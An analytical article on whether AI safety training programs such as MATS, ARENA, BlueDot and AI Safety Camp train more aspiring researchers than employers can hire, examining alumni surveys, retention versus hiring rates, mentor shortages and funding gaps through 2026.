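# Whether AI safety training programs produce more researchers than the field can hire

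## Training programs and the first complaints of too few jobs, to 2023

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Alignment research, its technical core, is the search for ways to make AI systems do what their developers intend. People in the field work on safety teams at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in small non-profits, in a few university groups, or alone on grants. Few degree courses prepare anyone for this work, so non-profits have built their own training programs. Since about 2022, critics have complained that these programs produce more aspiring researchers than the field can employ.

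### The programs and the usual route

Newcomers usually begin with an introductory course. The best-known is BlueDot Impact's part-time online course of readings and group discussion, which was called AGI Safety Fundamentals in 2023. Some people then attend a bootcamp, which lasts days or weeks and focuses on technical skills rather than original research. The main example is ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), which runs several weeks of machine-learning exercises in London. Others try a part-time project through AI Safety Camp, which forms small remote teams around a research idea, or SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research), which matches students and working professionals with a mentor for a few months.

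The next step is a research fellowship, a program of a few months in which participants do a research project under a mentor, usually with a stipend. The best known is MATS, the Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars program, which used to call its participants scholars and now calls them fellows. The last step is a job at a company or a non-profit.

People often skip steps, and many fellows were far from beginners. In a May 2023 post, *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, MATS said its median fellow was at master's or doctoral level in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only a tenth of fellows were undergraduates. It expected applicants to know alignment research about as well as someone who had finished the BlueDot course.

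Bootcamps can grow much faster than fellowships. MATS's co-director Ryan Kidd explained in a memo for discussion, *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023), that bootcamps need machine-learning tutors, who are abundant, unlike alignment researchers. Fellowships need experienced alignment researchers as mentors. One commenter under *AI safety field building projects I'd like to see* had heard that MATS and a proposed competitor at MIT could not both survive, because only about 15 people were capable of that kind of mentoring. Whatever the true number was, a fellowship with too few mentors has to turn away good applicants.

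### Surplus at entry and surplus at exit

The complaint about "too many researchers" can refer to two surpluses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A surplus at entry means that training programs have more capable applicants than places, while a surplus at exit means that they produce more capable graduates than there are jobs or lasting funding for.

Suppose 1,000 capable people apply to a training program with 50 places, and all 50 graduates find work. The program has turned away 950 capable applicants. If it expands to 200 places while employers still hire only 50 graduates, it turns away 800 applicants, and 150 graduates have no job. The number of rejected applicants is therefore, on its own, a poor argument either for adding training places or for the claim that graduates cannot find work.

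Absorptive capacity determines the surplus at exit. It is the number of new people that organisations can employ and supervise in a given time without loss of quality, and it depends only partly on money. An employer may have funds for a post but nobody to supervise the new hire, or may want an experienced research lead but find only recent graduates. Vacancies can therefore stay open while both queues grow.

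### The criticism of "mass movement building"

The complaints followed a recruiting drive. University clubs, retreats and workshops about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, multiplied in 2022 and 2023. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes the accompanying worry that organisers, many of whom were not experts in AI, wanted people to join and had little incentive to check whether their arguments were solid.

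Critics called this "mass movement building". In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd recalled an influential 2022 memo against it, without giving its author or title. In his account, the memo's argument was that fast growth would dilute the field's quality, not that there would be too few jobs. Kidd wrote that he did not really understand the concern, since grantmakers and "second-stage" programs such as ARENA and MATS could keep their standards high even if outreach drew in many weak candidates. That is a fair answer about quality, but it does not shorten the queue of applicants, because programs keep standards high by turning people away.

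The complaint about jobs appears in the MATS post of May 2023, which listed three criticisms and replied to them. The first was that programs were producing more aspiring researchers than there were "jobs or training pipelines". The second was that they were feeding AI hype and sending talent into capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. The third was that they were filling the field with naive or overly deferential people. MATS called all three real and important concerns but named no critics, and one reader asked for links to them. This early version of the jobs complaint is therefore worded by an organisation defending itself. The wording also combines the two kinds of surplus, since a shortage of jobs affects graduates and a shortage of training pipelines affects applicants.

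*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues, by contrast, that far fewer people were working on AI risk than an outsider would guess from the online talk about it. This is compatible with the complaint about too few jobs, since a field can have too few researchers for its problem and still have more candidates than its employers can hire.

### MATS's answer on jobs

MATS made four points in reply to the charge that its alumni could not all find jobs or funding.

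Three alumni had started teams or organisations that hired other people: a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an old alignment non-profit in Berkeley, and two new organisations, Leap Labs and Apollo Research. More were on the way, including a planned hub in Paris. According to Kidd, MIRI hired five people as soon as the alumnus arrived, despite a long hiring freeze. But in the same memo he observed that few alignment organisations had appeared despite massive interest, and that Redwood Research, another Berkeley non-profit, had shrunk partly because it could not train or hire enough research managers. Apollo had created jobs, but Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently started it, reported in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that many more candidates in its current hiring round met a reasonable bar than it could hire.

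In May 2023, MATS also expected interest in AI to bring in new organisations and funders, and wanted competent safety researchers in place when they came. By September, this had not happened in a way that helped new graduates much. Ajeya Cotra, who handled technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, replied to Hobbhahn's post in the comments. She wrote that the foundation wanted to spend more, but she was the only person there who worked mainly on technical research grants. She had no team yet and had held off on open calls because she could not have kept up with the applications. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker that supported many individual researchers, said it was short of both money and strategic direction. He guessed that even with double the donations, the fund would prioritise independent researchers and existing grantees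 over most new organisations.

MATS also pointed to its four-month extension, arguing that two months is sometimes too short to tell who is truly promising and that the extension gives fellows longer to show it. This helps identify the strongest fellows, but if employers have 20 posts and fill all of them, it changes only who gets those posts. It adds jobs only where an employer would otherwise have left a post empty because it lacked a candidate it trusted, or where a stronger record wins a fellow a grant. MATS added that it probably sped researchers up in ways that immediate hiring does not show, but it offered no comparison with what participants would have done without the program.

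MATS also counted alumni who returned to academia or industry as successes, provided they did more alignment-relevant work there or gained skills for a later alignment job. Without follow-up, almost any career fits this definition. A doctoral student who changes her thesis topic to alignment has moved into the field, but a software engineer who might apply for a safety job in three years has not yet done so, and he counts as a success only if the job exists by then.

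In response to the charge about capabilities research, MATS said it thought most fellows would have ended up in AI or machine learning even without the program. On that view, a graduate who finds no safety job can still take ordinary AI work, but the field has used scarce mentoring on someone who then leaves, perhaps to make AI more capable. MATS judged, giving reasons but no data, that one additional median fellow in safety was worth five to ten additional median capabilities researchers. By that ratio, a cohort could lose a few people this way and still do good overall.

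### Hobbhahn's estimate

Hobbhahn wrote the fullest early argument that the field had more talent than jobs, though he warned readers that he was biased because he had just founded an organisation. His best guess was that there were 2 to 20 times as many available people as places. The lower figure counts people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of being hired, and the higher figure counts those who could do so within half a year or less, given decent mentorship.

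He acknowledged that he had no solid methodology, and he kept the underlying numbers private. He based the range on seven impressions. Two came from rejections by training programs, one from MATS and the other from two courses that Redwood had run, MLAB and REMIX. A third came from people he considered hirable who struggled to find full-time work after MATS. The other four concerned the wider labour market: applications to Apollo, rejections at Anthropic, DeepMind and other employers, machine-learning professionals who wanted to switch fields, and conversations with people who were hiring.

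Only the MATS graduates are direct evidence of a surplus among people leaving the programs. The program rejections show a surplus of people trying to enter them, and the employers' rejections mix graduates with people who had never attended a program. The same person could also be counted several times, after rejections from MATS in spring and from Apollo and Anthropic in autumn, and someone working from impressions cannot correct for that. Hobbhahn also did not define a "place". If he meant vacancies in a given season, a factor of 2 is a fairly ordinary job market, in which half the qualified applicants miss out, but if he meant every position in the field, it implies a very large number of qualified people without a job in it.

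The upper figure is also weak because it assumes decent mentorship, which was among the scarcest things in the field. It is better read as a guess at how many people could become useful if mentorship were plentiful.

One commenter asked why some of the advertised salaries were so high if the pool of applicants was so large, and the thread did not settle the question. Safety organisations compete with technology companies for engineers, which would keep pay high however many people applied. High pay would also make sense if employers wanted a few particular people who were not among the applicants.

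### More organisations, or more independent research

Independent research, done without an employer and usually funded by a short grant or savings, was the common fallback for people without a job. Hobbhahn called it a band-aid. He argued that almost nobody with a family or an established career will take the risk, and that in his experience women avoided it more often than men, though he stressed that this was anecdotal. Most people also do better work in a team, and the grants had become hard to get.

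One reply to the post partly supports him. It came from an experienced machine-learning engineer who had led a team in his previous job. He had worked alone on alignment for about a year and a half, at first with a small grant. Many organisations had turned him down, and he was considering a part-time job in ordinary machine learning just to have colleagues again. He later added that the post had connected him with a good position. This is a single case, but it suggests that some of the apparent surplus came from employers and candidates failing to find each other.

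Hobbhahn's own remedy was to create more organisations. He estimated that 100 to 500 people worked full-time on alignment, compared with roughly 130,000 on the Manhattan Project and 400,000 on the Apollo program. If alignment is about as hard, he argued, the field has to grow about a thousandfold. One prominent forecast at the time put transformative AI at 2040, about 15 years away, which would require tenfold growth every five years. Hobbhahn expected such AI by 2033 or earlier and wanted most of the growth to come before it, so he called for tenfold growth every two years. He thought a handful of existing organisations could achieve tenfold growth in four years, but probably not in two.

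The comparison is loose, because most of the people on the Manhattan Project built and ran plants, and alignment has no obvious equivalent of that work. The narrower point, that existing employers grow slowly, is more convincing. A commenter who had asked several organisations why they did not hire more people came away thinking that growth is harder than it looks, because large groups are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one team's mistakes damage the reputation of the others.

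Hobbhahn also thought little would be lost even if more than half of the new organisations closed, because most of their staff would otherwise have done no safety work and some might have joined capabilities teams. He proposed that funders offer each group of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 for a year of research, including salaries, computing and office costs. The main evidence against him is Cotra's comment that, in Open Philanthropy's experience, seed money for new organisations often led to complications that academic and career-transition grants did not, especially when the founders were young and inexperienced. The foundation therefore set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person to retrain.

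### Mentors, agendas and the best few

Hobbhahn addressed several objections to his plan, including many people's view that the real shortage was of mentors. He agreed that this was a huge bottleneck but argued that every senior researcher was once a junior one, that many fairly junior people would already make good mentors, and that capable mentors at the big companies had little reason to take on newcomers. New organisations would give people somewhere to learn to supervise. This is plausible over several years, but in the short run the least experienced employers would have to do the most teaching, and Kidd had named a lack of research managers as one reason Redwood shrank.

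A related objection was that the field lacked good research agendas, which would leave a new organisation with nothing to work on. Hobbhahn replied that a young group could spend its first year replicating or extending other people's work and find its own direction later. He knew many people without leadership experience whom he would trust to run an agenda for three to ten researchers. Kidd, however, thought continually useful research required a lead who "owned" a threat model, an account of how AI could cause harm, and a theory of how the work would prevent it. He thought this because alignment offers little ground truth, so a group on the wrong track gets few signs that it is. Kidd allowed that mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, might be an exception, and a junior team could probably start there more safely than in theoretical research.

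The harshest objection was that a few exceptional researchers produce most of the value and already get jobs, so the rest hardly matter. Hobbhahn answered that nobody can reliably identify those few in advance, that they achieve more with a team around them, and that 100 to 500 people would be too few even if only a small number could contribute. He added that the same argument could justify stopping at any number, whether 500 or a million. His best reply is the difficulty of identifying these researchers early, which is also why MATS wanted a longer program. His point about arbitrary cutoffs is weaker because it supports a field of 10,000 no more than one of 500.

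He also dismissed the worry that new organisations would struggle to find operations staff. He had shared it before he started Apollo, but then found good candidates. Later evidence on hiring suggests the worry was justified.

Hobbhahn's 2-to-20 range was loose, but he also gave one benchmark that someone could check. He wanted at least half of all MATS fellows to be hired immediately after the program, and in September 2023 he thought the field was far from that.

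## What alumni records show, 2024 to 2026

Testing Hobbhahn's benchmark requires knowing how many graduates looked for a job and how many got one. Programs have mostly published a retention rate instead, meaning the share of alumni still working on AI safety at some later date. That rate can be very different from the share of job seekers who were hired.

### MATS's first four cohorts

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 49% were working or interning on alignment or AI control, which is research on keeping untrustworthy AI systems from doing damage. Another 29% were doing independent alignment research. MATS reported the combined figure of 78%. One respondent was working on AI capabilities.

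The 49% comes closest to a hiring figure, but it includes internships, and respondents chose their own category. MATS quoted typical descriptions of what alumni were doing, including one alumnus who was in the first year of graduate school and continuing a MATS project, and another who was still in training, working on an AI Safety Camp project.

MATS also asked about job applications, and about 39 people, or 54%, had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. If all 39 gave details, 25 people took a job, about a third of the respondents. The success rate of job-seekers is unknown because the question left out anyone rejected earlier, so a graduate who never got past a first interview looks the same in the results as one who never applied. Some were struggling. One alumnus had been applying for safety positions "for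 years now" and found short grants too stressful, and 39% of respondents said job recommendations would help them.

If the 72 replies are 46% of the total, there were about 156 alumni, and about 84 did not reply. The reported 78% still in the field is 56 people. The true rate could be anywhere from 36% (56 of 156), if none of the 84 were still in the field, to 90% (140 of 156), if all of them were. The same calculation gives a range of 22% to 76% for the share employed or interning.

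Neither extreme is likely. If the alumni who did not respond had stayed in the field at half the respondents' rate, the overall figure would be about 57%. People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true figure is probably below 78%, although busy people with good jobs skip surveys too. Hobbhahn's benchmark of one half falls within the range for employment, so this survey cannot show whether MATS met it. The survey also covered alumni's current work, which for the earliest cohort was their work about two years after the program.

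### Still in the field, but not hired

In spring and summer 2024, 36 fellows stayed on for MATS's four-month extension. They had passed a second selection, which required a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and outside funding. About five months after the extension ended, 18 of them completed a follow-up survey or interview.

Eleven of the 18 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, and four more (22%) were doing some safety-related work. MATS also broke the group down by position:

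- six (33%) were doing independent research;
- four (22%) were pursuing a PhD;
- three (17%) had no employment as of December 2024;
- one (6%) worked at a technical safety organisation;
- one (6%) was building skills in industry, outside AI safety;
- one had co-founded a new safety organisation, Decode Research.

Elsewhere in the same retrospective, MATS reported that about 17% were at established organisations. That would be three people, and the figure presumably includes employers outside safety. For the same 18 people, the retention rate is 61%, or 83% if part-time work counts, and the hiring rate is between 6% and 17%.

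Retention rates differ from hiring rates because they count anyone still working on AI safety, including people who are living on savings while writing a paper, on a six-month grant, or in a second fellowship. Hiring rates count only people an employer has hired. Retention can stay high in a field with no vacancies, as long as people are committed and the grants last. It can also fall when the job market is good, if graduates find something they prefer elsewhere.

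Some people without an employer shouldn't be counted as surplus, because they are doctoral students with an income and a supervisor, or because they prefer to work independently. But most of this group had wanted a job. In a survey near the end of the extension, almost all of the 16 fellows who responded hoped to join an existing organisation as their first or second choice. Many wanted to join the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to join one and succeeded, though one person got a technical job outside safety at a frontier lab.

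MATS said the unemployment showed that it had partly failed to prepare participants for life after the program, and blamed weak backup plans and gaps in technical skill. It also acknowledged that there were fewer safety positions than interested researchers. Only 18 people replied, so each one changes the result by almost six percentage points, and the 17% is a poor estimate of unemployment among MATS graduates generally. Still, some people whom MATS had selected twice were without work five months later.

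### Newer figures from MATS

Both of those records describe people who trained in 2024 or earlier. MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, 106 of which went into its table of outcomes. MATS warned that the replies came mainly from engaged and successful alumni, and treated the results as an upper bound.

The results are also inconsistent. The table puts between 83% and 100% of each cohort at an AI safety organisation, while the accompanying text gives a range of 50% to "80%+". The table also puts between 50% and 100% of each cohort at a frontier lab, so the two categories must overlap heavily. Of the 106 people, 33 came from the summer 2025 program or its extension and had barely finished, if at all, so they could not yet show where graduates end up. Although the survey is newer than the 2024 ones, it is worse evidence about hiring.

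When recruiting for summer 2026, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. Another 2026 MATS announcement limited that figure to people who graduated before 2025, and added that 10% had co-founded AI safety startups that were still active. In 2024, MATS had told a reader that it was tracing where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information. If the 80% comes from that tracing, non-response affects it less than it affected the earlier 78%. But it is still a retention rate, and it excludes 2025 graduates, who are the most likely to be looking for a first job.

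### ARENA in 2026

The most recent detailed figures come from ARENA, the London bootcamp. It asked participants about their job plans on the last day of its seventh edition, in January and February 2026, and its eighth, in May and June.

| | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 370 | 571 |
| Participants who finished | 29 | 26 |
| Confirmed full-time job in AI safety | none reported | 6 |
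| In a hiring process | 4 | 6 |
| Actively applying | 14 | 8 |
| Planning to apply | 11 | 5 |

All six people with confirmed jobs had their offers before ARENA 8.0 began. The course may have prepared them for the work, but it did not get them hired, so it does not explain the apparent big improvement on the previous edition. Two of the six hiring processes, and one of the four in the earlier edition, came about through attending ARENA.

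Neither edition had produced a confirmed job by its last day. That doesn't count much against a five-week course, and many participants will want a research fellowship before they look for a permanent post. ARENA described the results of the eighth edition as an "exceptional return into the AI safety talent pool", which is premature when 13 of the 26 were still applying or planning to apply. After the seventh edition, it had called the job market "highly competitive". A survey of the same people a year later would show much more clearly whether they could find work.

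ARENA's figures are better evidence about entry to the program. It made 30 offers from 571 applications, about one in nineteen, whereas its sixth edition had drawn only about 280 applications. MATS had a similar ratio for summer 2026, with about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers. Many of these applicants would not have been suitable, so the totals exaggerate the surplus at entry. MATS advanced about 600 people, five for each offer, to the stage where mentors choose their fellows. But it picked them by rank, so that number doesn't show how many could have done the work either.

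### Nine fellowships compared

In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 profiles of people who had taken part in any of nine fellowships, including MATS and several in AI policy. He estimated that about 80% were working in AI safety. He made the estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, without formally defining what counted as working in the field, and he asked readers to treat it as a rough indication.

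Clay's sample is also skewed. It covers only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimates is a third to a half of all alumni, and some were still in the program. One commenter noted that he found 218 MATS profiles, while MATS reported 446 alumni. People who leave AI safety have less reason to keep a fellowship on their profile, which would push the 80% up. Clay was encouraged that his figure matched the one MATS reports for itself, but a third of his profiles come from MATS, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

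Clay's count of repeat fellowships required less judgement. Seventy-two people, or 11.1%, had done another fellowship afterwards. The share was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA, which Clay thought might serve as a feeder for other fellowships. He considered the overall rate of repetition inefficient because he had chosen programs that ought to lead directly to a job.

One commenter replied that a fellowship combines mentoring with money for changing careers, and that some people need three months of it and others six. Another compared it to students doing several internships before they graduate. The difference between ERA and MATS fits this view if people move from less senior programs to more senior ones. But a graduate who took another stipend because they couldn't find a job would have the same LinkedIn history. Telling the two apart would require asking these 72 people whether they had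 applied for jobs between fellowships. For now, all of them count as retained, and each took a place that a newcomer could have had.

### What a program changed

Selective programs admit people who were already likely to enter the field, so even a perfect employment record would not show that a program had any effect. A program's counterfactual effect is the difference between what participants did and what they would have done without it.

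Leaving out alumni who already worked in AI safety, or wanted to, can greatly reduce the number of entrants credited to a course. BlueDot Impact's 2022 alignment course accepted 342 people, and by early 2024 its organisers could identify 123 (36%) who were working roughly full-time on AI safety. Eighteen of them had already been doing so when they were accepted. Of the 105 who entered the field later, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20, about 6% of those accepted, had stated no such plan, and the organisers believed that most of them would not have entered the field without the course.

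So the course has a success rate of 36% or 6%, depending on how success is defined. The lower figure is the organisers' judgement and could be too high or too low. Some of the 85 might have given up without the course, and some of the 20 might have entered the field through a friend or another program. The course probably also helped people start sooner, which neither figure measures. At £440 a student, it cost roughly £7,500 for each of the 20.

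Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, made a similar estimate for the camp's participants. The camp's organisers commissioned the study from Arb Research, a consultancy whose two directors were camp alumni, though Holton investigated independently. He and his colleagues surveyed past participants and traced the careers of 101 people from three earlier editions of the camp.

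The survey drew 24 replies, and four respondents (16.7%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research. If it was pivotal for none of the roughly 225 participants who did not reply, the rate drops to 1.6%. The career tracing did not depend on survey replies. It found 21 people who had published on AI or AI safety since the camp, apart from their camp project, but not before it. After Holton and Yagudin removed those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, eight remained (7.9%). They settled on a rate of 5% to 10%, at a cost of about $12,000 to $30,000 for each additional researcher, which is less than their estimate of roughly $80,000 to fund a researcher for a year.

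The estimate comes from editions held several years ago, and it counts publications, so someone it treats as a new researcher may not have a job. Holton and Yagudin pointed out that training more researchers does not advance a field that lacks the money to employ them. If programs produce more graduates than the field can hire, it would also be harder to argue that any one program adds researchers to the field. Suppose a course brings in 20 people who would otherwise have stayed away, and all 20 find jobs. If equally good candidates would have filled those jobs anyway, the field has no more researchers than it would have had without the course.

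In MATS's 2025 survey, 32 respondents said the program had improved their skills, 30 said it had strengthened their résumé, and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. A reference, like the extra months of the extension, may only change who gets a post, whereas better skills make a person more useful in any job.

### AI Safety Camp's shortage of money

The evaluation appeared while the camp was close to shutting down. Ellen and Linsefors wrote in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (January 2024) that they were running the ninth edition, for 130 participants, without funding and could not afford to do so again. They needed $28,000 for even a minimal version the following year.

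The camp struggled for money while applications rose, but the reasons people gave in public were about quality, not whether the field already had enough trainees. Thomas Kwa, a commenter, suspected that the strongest applicants now went to MATS, and he argued that counting new researchers misses the point if a few people produce most of the valuable work. Oliver Habryka, who had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, recommended against a grant because he was unexcited by almost all of the proposed projects and the people leading them.

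Linsefors replied that the camp was never meant to compete with MATS. She argued that after MATS has taken the best-known mentors and the top applicants, dozens of people able to mentor and hundreds worth mentoring remain. Some of the camp's participants later got into MATS, which supports her view that selective programs overlook capable people. Her argument concerns the surplus of candidates for training, not who will employ them afterwards.

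The camp survived on small donations. Its tenth edition raised $65,500 through Manifund, a crowdfunding site, and received 405 applications, up 65%. By the start of 2026 it had run 11 editions and was raising money for a twelfth. In late January, Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* on Manifund showed no donations towards a minimum of $20,000. A separate appeal by AI Safety Camp put the edition's basic costs at $126,000 and offered matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker.

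In its earlier appeal for the eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp reported that its alumni had taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded ten organisations. Those are totals since the first camp in 2018, and the organisers counted only the positions they knew about, so the figures don't give a hiring rate either. Although the organisers were asking for money to train more people, they conceded in the same appeal that many programs now trained newcomers and that the field's bottlenecks had moved to funding for salaries and the management of organisations.

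## Why jobs stay open while trained juniors wait, 2025 to 2026

### The number of fellows in 2026

In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation, which both run training programs, estimated that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year. They expected about seven programs for other work, such as journalism, politics and founding organisations, to train only about 300. Both figures come from *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, the post in which they launched a program for generalists, who run programs, operations, hiring, grants or organisations and do not do research.

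The larger figure is a forecast. Kairos and Constellation took it from a separate analysis, which they did not publish with the post, that extrapolated from data ending in late 2024. Weronika Zurek's review of the published evidence, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), gives the same range but only repeats their estimate, so it still has a single source.

The forecast also includes part-time and remote programs, such as AI Safety Camp and SPAR. In the comments under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd put SPAR's latest intake at about 300 people, roughly three times that of MATS. He explained that a program grows more easily if it is remote, pays no stipends and accepts part-timers. SPAR's spring 2026 round was its largest yet, with more than 130 projects, some in biosecurity. Two intakes of 300 in one year would make up about a quarter of the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in the forecast.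 Part-timers often already have a job or are studying for a degree.

The figure of 300 for other programs is also a high estimate, because it includes Pathfinder, Kairos's fellowship for university group organisers, most of whom still intend to become researchers.

The supply of fellows kept growing during 2026. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the organization's largest program so far, with 100 mentors. MATS then added an autumn cohort to run three cohorts a year. Yet Zurek found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, either because too few capable people applied or because selectors overlooked some who did. She thought the second explanation quite likely, because staff who receive thousands of applications can spend very little time on each.

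### Too few people to supervise

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. Their answers explain why an employer with money, an open post and many good applications can still fail to hire.

Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work drops. Suppose a non-profit has four senior researchers who each supervise two juniors, the most they can manage. If a grant doubles its budget, the non-profit still cannot take on a ninth junior until it hires a fifth senior researcher. That job stays open until it finds someone experienced enough to supervise, however many recent graduates apply.

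Employers in this position hire people who need hardly any supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda and contribute straight away. They also become very wary of hiring mistakes, because a weak hire uses up the supervision they are short of. So they rely above all on having worked with the candidate, or on a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know. They learn more from such a recommendation than from credentials, interviews or even publications. They give little weight to professors' letters, because professors routinely call their students brilliant.

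A fellowship helps because a mentor watches the fellow work for months and can then vouch for them. But several employers told Teichman that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. A fellow who leaves with a lukewarm reference, or one from a mentor employers don't know, may be capable and still wait for a job. Some people may take a second fellowship mainly to get a second reference.

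The mentor shortage that Hobbhahn described in 2023 tends to sustain itself, because employers who hire only experienced people depend on others to train them.

Kidd's figures don't quite fit this account. He reported that applications to mentor at MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year, faster than applications from fellows, and that MATS had accepted only 27% of would-be mentors for winter 2026, down from 100% in summer 2022. Many people are evidently willing to mentor for a season, but managing an employee for years is a larger commitment, and some of the would-be mentors MATS rejected may have been fairly junior themselves.

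The interviews are limited evidence. MATS chose the organisations, and Teichman summarised his impressions without counting how many interviewees made each point. Few of the interviews concerned governance. MATS also stands to benefit from the finding that fellowships are a crucial route to a job. Zurek mentions BlueDot research that also found a shortage of senior researchers, but she warns that most of her review relies on MATS and Kidd.

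### Headcount limits and internal hiring

Internal limits on headcount stopped some larger organisations from hiring, even though they had people who could have supervised more staff. More senior researchers or better-trained juniors would not lead to more hiring there.

One critic of Kidd's post disagreed about large employers. He argued that anyone who simply wanted the field to grow should join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the non-profit FAR.AI, because they could absorb a lot of talent, though he thought the consequences would be bad in many cases. Both views can be right, since a company may hire hundreds of people in a year while one of its safety teams waits for permission to fill a single position.

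Fellowships also hardly prepare anyone for some of the safety work at AI companies. Research teams there test new ideas, and implementation teams build those ideas into products. The implementation teams have to reduce harmful answers, for example, without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Nobody can learn implementation work outside the companies, and it takes software engineering skills that people usually acquire over years in industry, so the companies fill many of these jobs with engineers they already employ. Outside fellows have a better chance in research, particularly if they specialize in something like testing language models.

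### Automation and junior work

Some teams at AI companies told MATS that the way they work had completely changed in three years. They were moving towards AI agents that build whole software features without help, and senior engineers got much more out of these agents than juniors did. Senior engineers notice when the generated code is badly designed and correct it, whereas juniors often accept it and end up with tangled code that someone else has to rewrite.

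Employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. They also expected to put more value on research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing. So a tool that makes each researcher more productive could leave newcomers worse off, at least if employers use it to do the simple tasks juniors used to learn on.

MATS sorts researchers and their colleagues into three types. Iterators run experiments on an existing agenda, Connectors create new agendas, and Amplifiers manage and support research. When interviewed, technical employers mostly wanted Iterators, but a majority expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. MATS had used the same types in its 2024 report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. It later said that Connectors were less in demand then because one founder usually set the agenda and everyone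 else iterated on it.

Kidd wrote that MATS places its fellows mostly as Iterators, the type whose work employers most expect AI to take over. He thought mentors might soon start to care more about strategic knowledge again. MATS told a reader that it had not formally checked how well the 2024 forecasts had held up, so its newer forecasts deserve some caution.

### The case that generalists are scarcer

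Clay, who compared the nine fellowships, argued in August 2025 that the field was training people for the wrong jobs. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for people who did not want to do research, and none of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants. He reasoned that someone who just misses the bar for research might be outstanding in government or advocacy but never gets into the field, while many of the people running organisations entered as researchers and are now using their second-best skill.

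Clay illustrated this with two candidates for a senior management job. One had gone through MATS, become a researcher and been promoted to research manager. The other had an MBA and years of management experience at a technology company, and had discovered AI safety in mid-career. Clay thought employers would prefer the first because MATS looks like proof of commitment, even though it was a step in that person's research career.

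An experienced hiring manager replied that he would choose the researcher over the manager, but for a different reason. He could teach a researcher to be an adequate manager, and had done so, but he could not teach a manager enough about the technical work to set priorities well. A former civil servant who teaches university mathematics agreed. He had taught technical skills to non-technical people at an organisation in effective altruism, the wider movement from which much of AI safety grew, and all of them dropped out.

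That answer works well for jobs that involve choosing between research projects, but poorly for jobs in events, recruitment or finance. The hiring manager also conceded part of Clay's point. He had hired four people with less conventional backgrounds. He thought he might have passed over two or three of them if whoever read their applications had not recognised what made them stand out, whereas everyone in the field recognises MATS.

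Clay's evidence about demand was weaker. He relied on conversations and a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, which has many causes besides AI. Kairos and Constellation reported more specifically that, in their experience and that of organisations they knew, a research opening drew dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings often drew hundreds of applications but only zero to five qualified applicants.

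The first half of that claim is some evidence of a surplus of people finishing training programs although, as with Hobbhahn's estimate, one person may have sent several of the applications. The second half depends on what "qualified" means. Kairos and Constellation counted people as qualified if they were strongly committed to the mission, knew AI safety well and were generally competent. They drew mainly on recent searches for people who knew more than an introductory course teaches. They agreed that employers can usually hire accountants, lawyers and personnel staff from outside the field. They described a shortage in jobs such as program management, where someone has to judge which opportunities matter. People usually acquire the knowledge of the field this takes in fellowships, most of which select for research.

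Both organisations used the same post to recruit for their new Generator Residency, so they had a reason to stress the gap, but they also had direct experience of it. Kairos had doubled in size in six months, planned to double again in the next six, and had ten openings in events, group support, incubation and special projects. It also runs SPAR, so some of the demand for generalists comes from the growth of the programs that train researchers.

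Zurek found the worst shortage among senior operations staff, such as heads of operations and chiefs of staff. Employers want people with both experience and commitment to the mission, but mostly meet committed juniors or experienced people without that commitment. Research managers were also scarce, although she thinks a good one need not be a great researcher. She cited an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, which total hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A few unfilled grantmaking jobs can delay many other people's salaries. She found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders.

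### Experienced people who cannot get in

The interview series that began with *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* suggests that experienced professionals from other fields do not find work in AI safety easily, despite the apparent scarcity of generalists. Its second round, in 2026, covered 18 professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who led organisations or worked on recruitment. The professionals averaged 15 years of experience, in areas such as law, government, health care and technology.

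One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including a work trial and two tests totalling eight hours. For seven candidates, carrying on no longer seemed sustainable. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Five people involved in hiring described checks on candidates' values that really measured familiarity with the community, such as which events they had attended and whether they used the right vocabulary.

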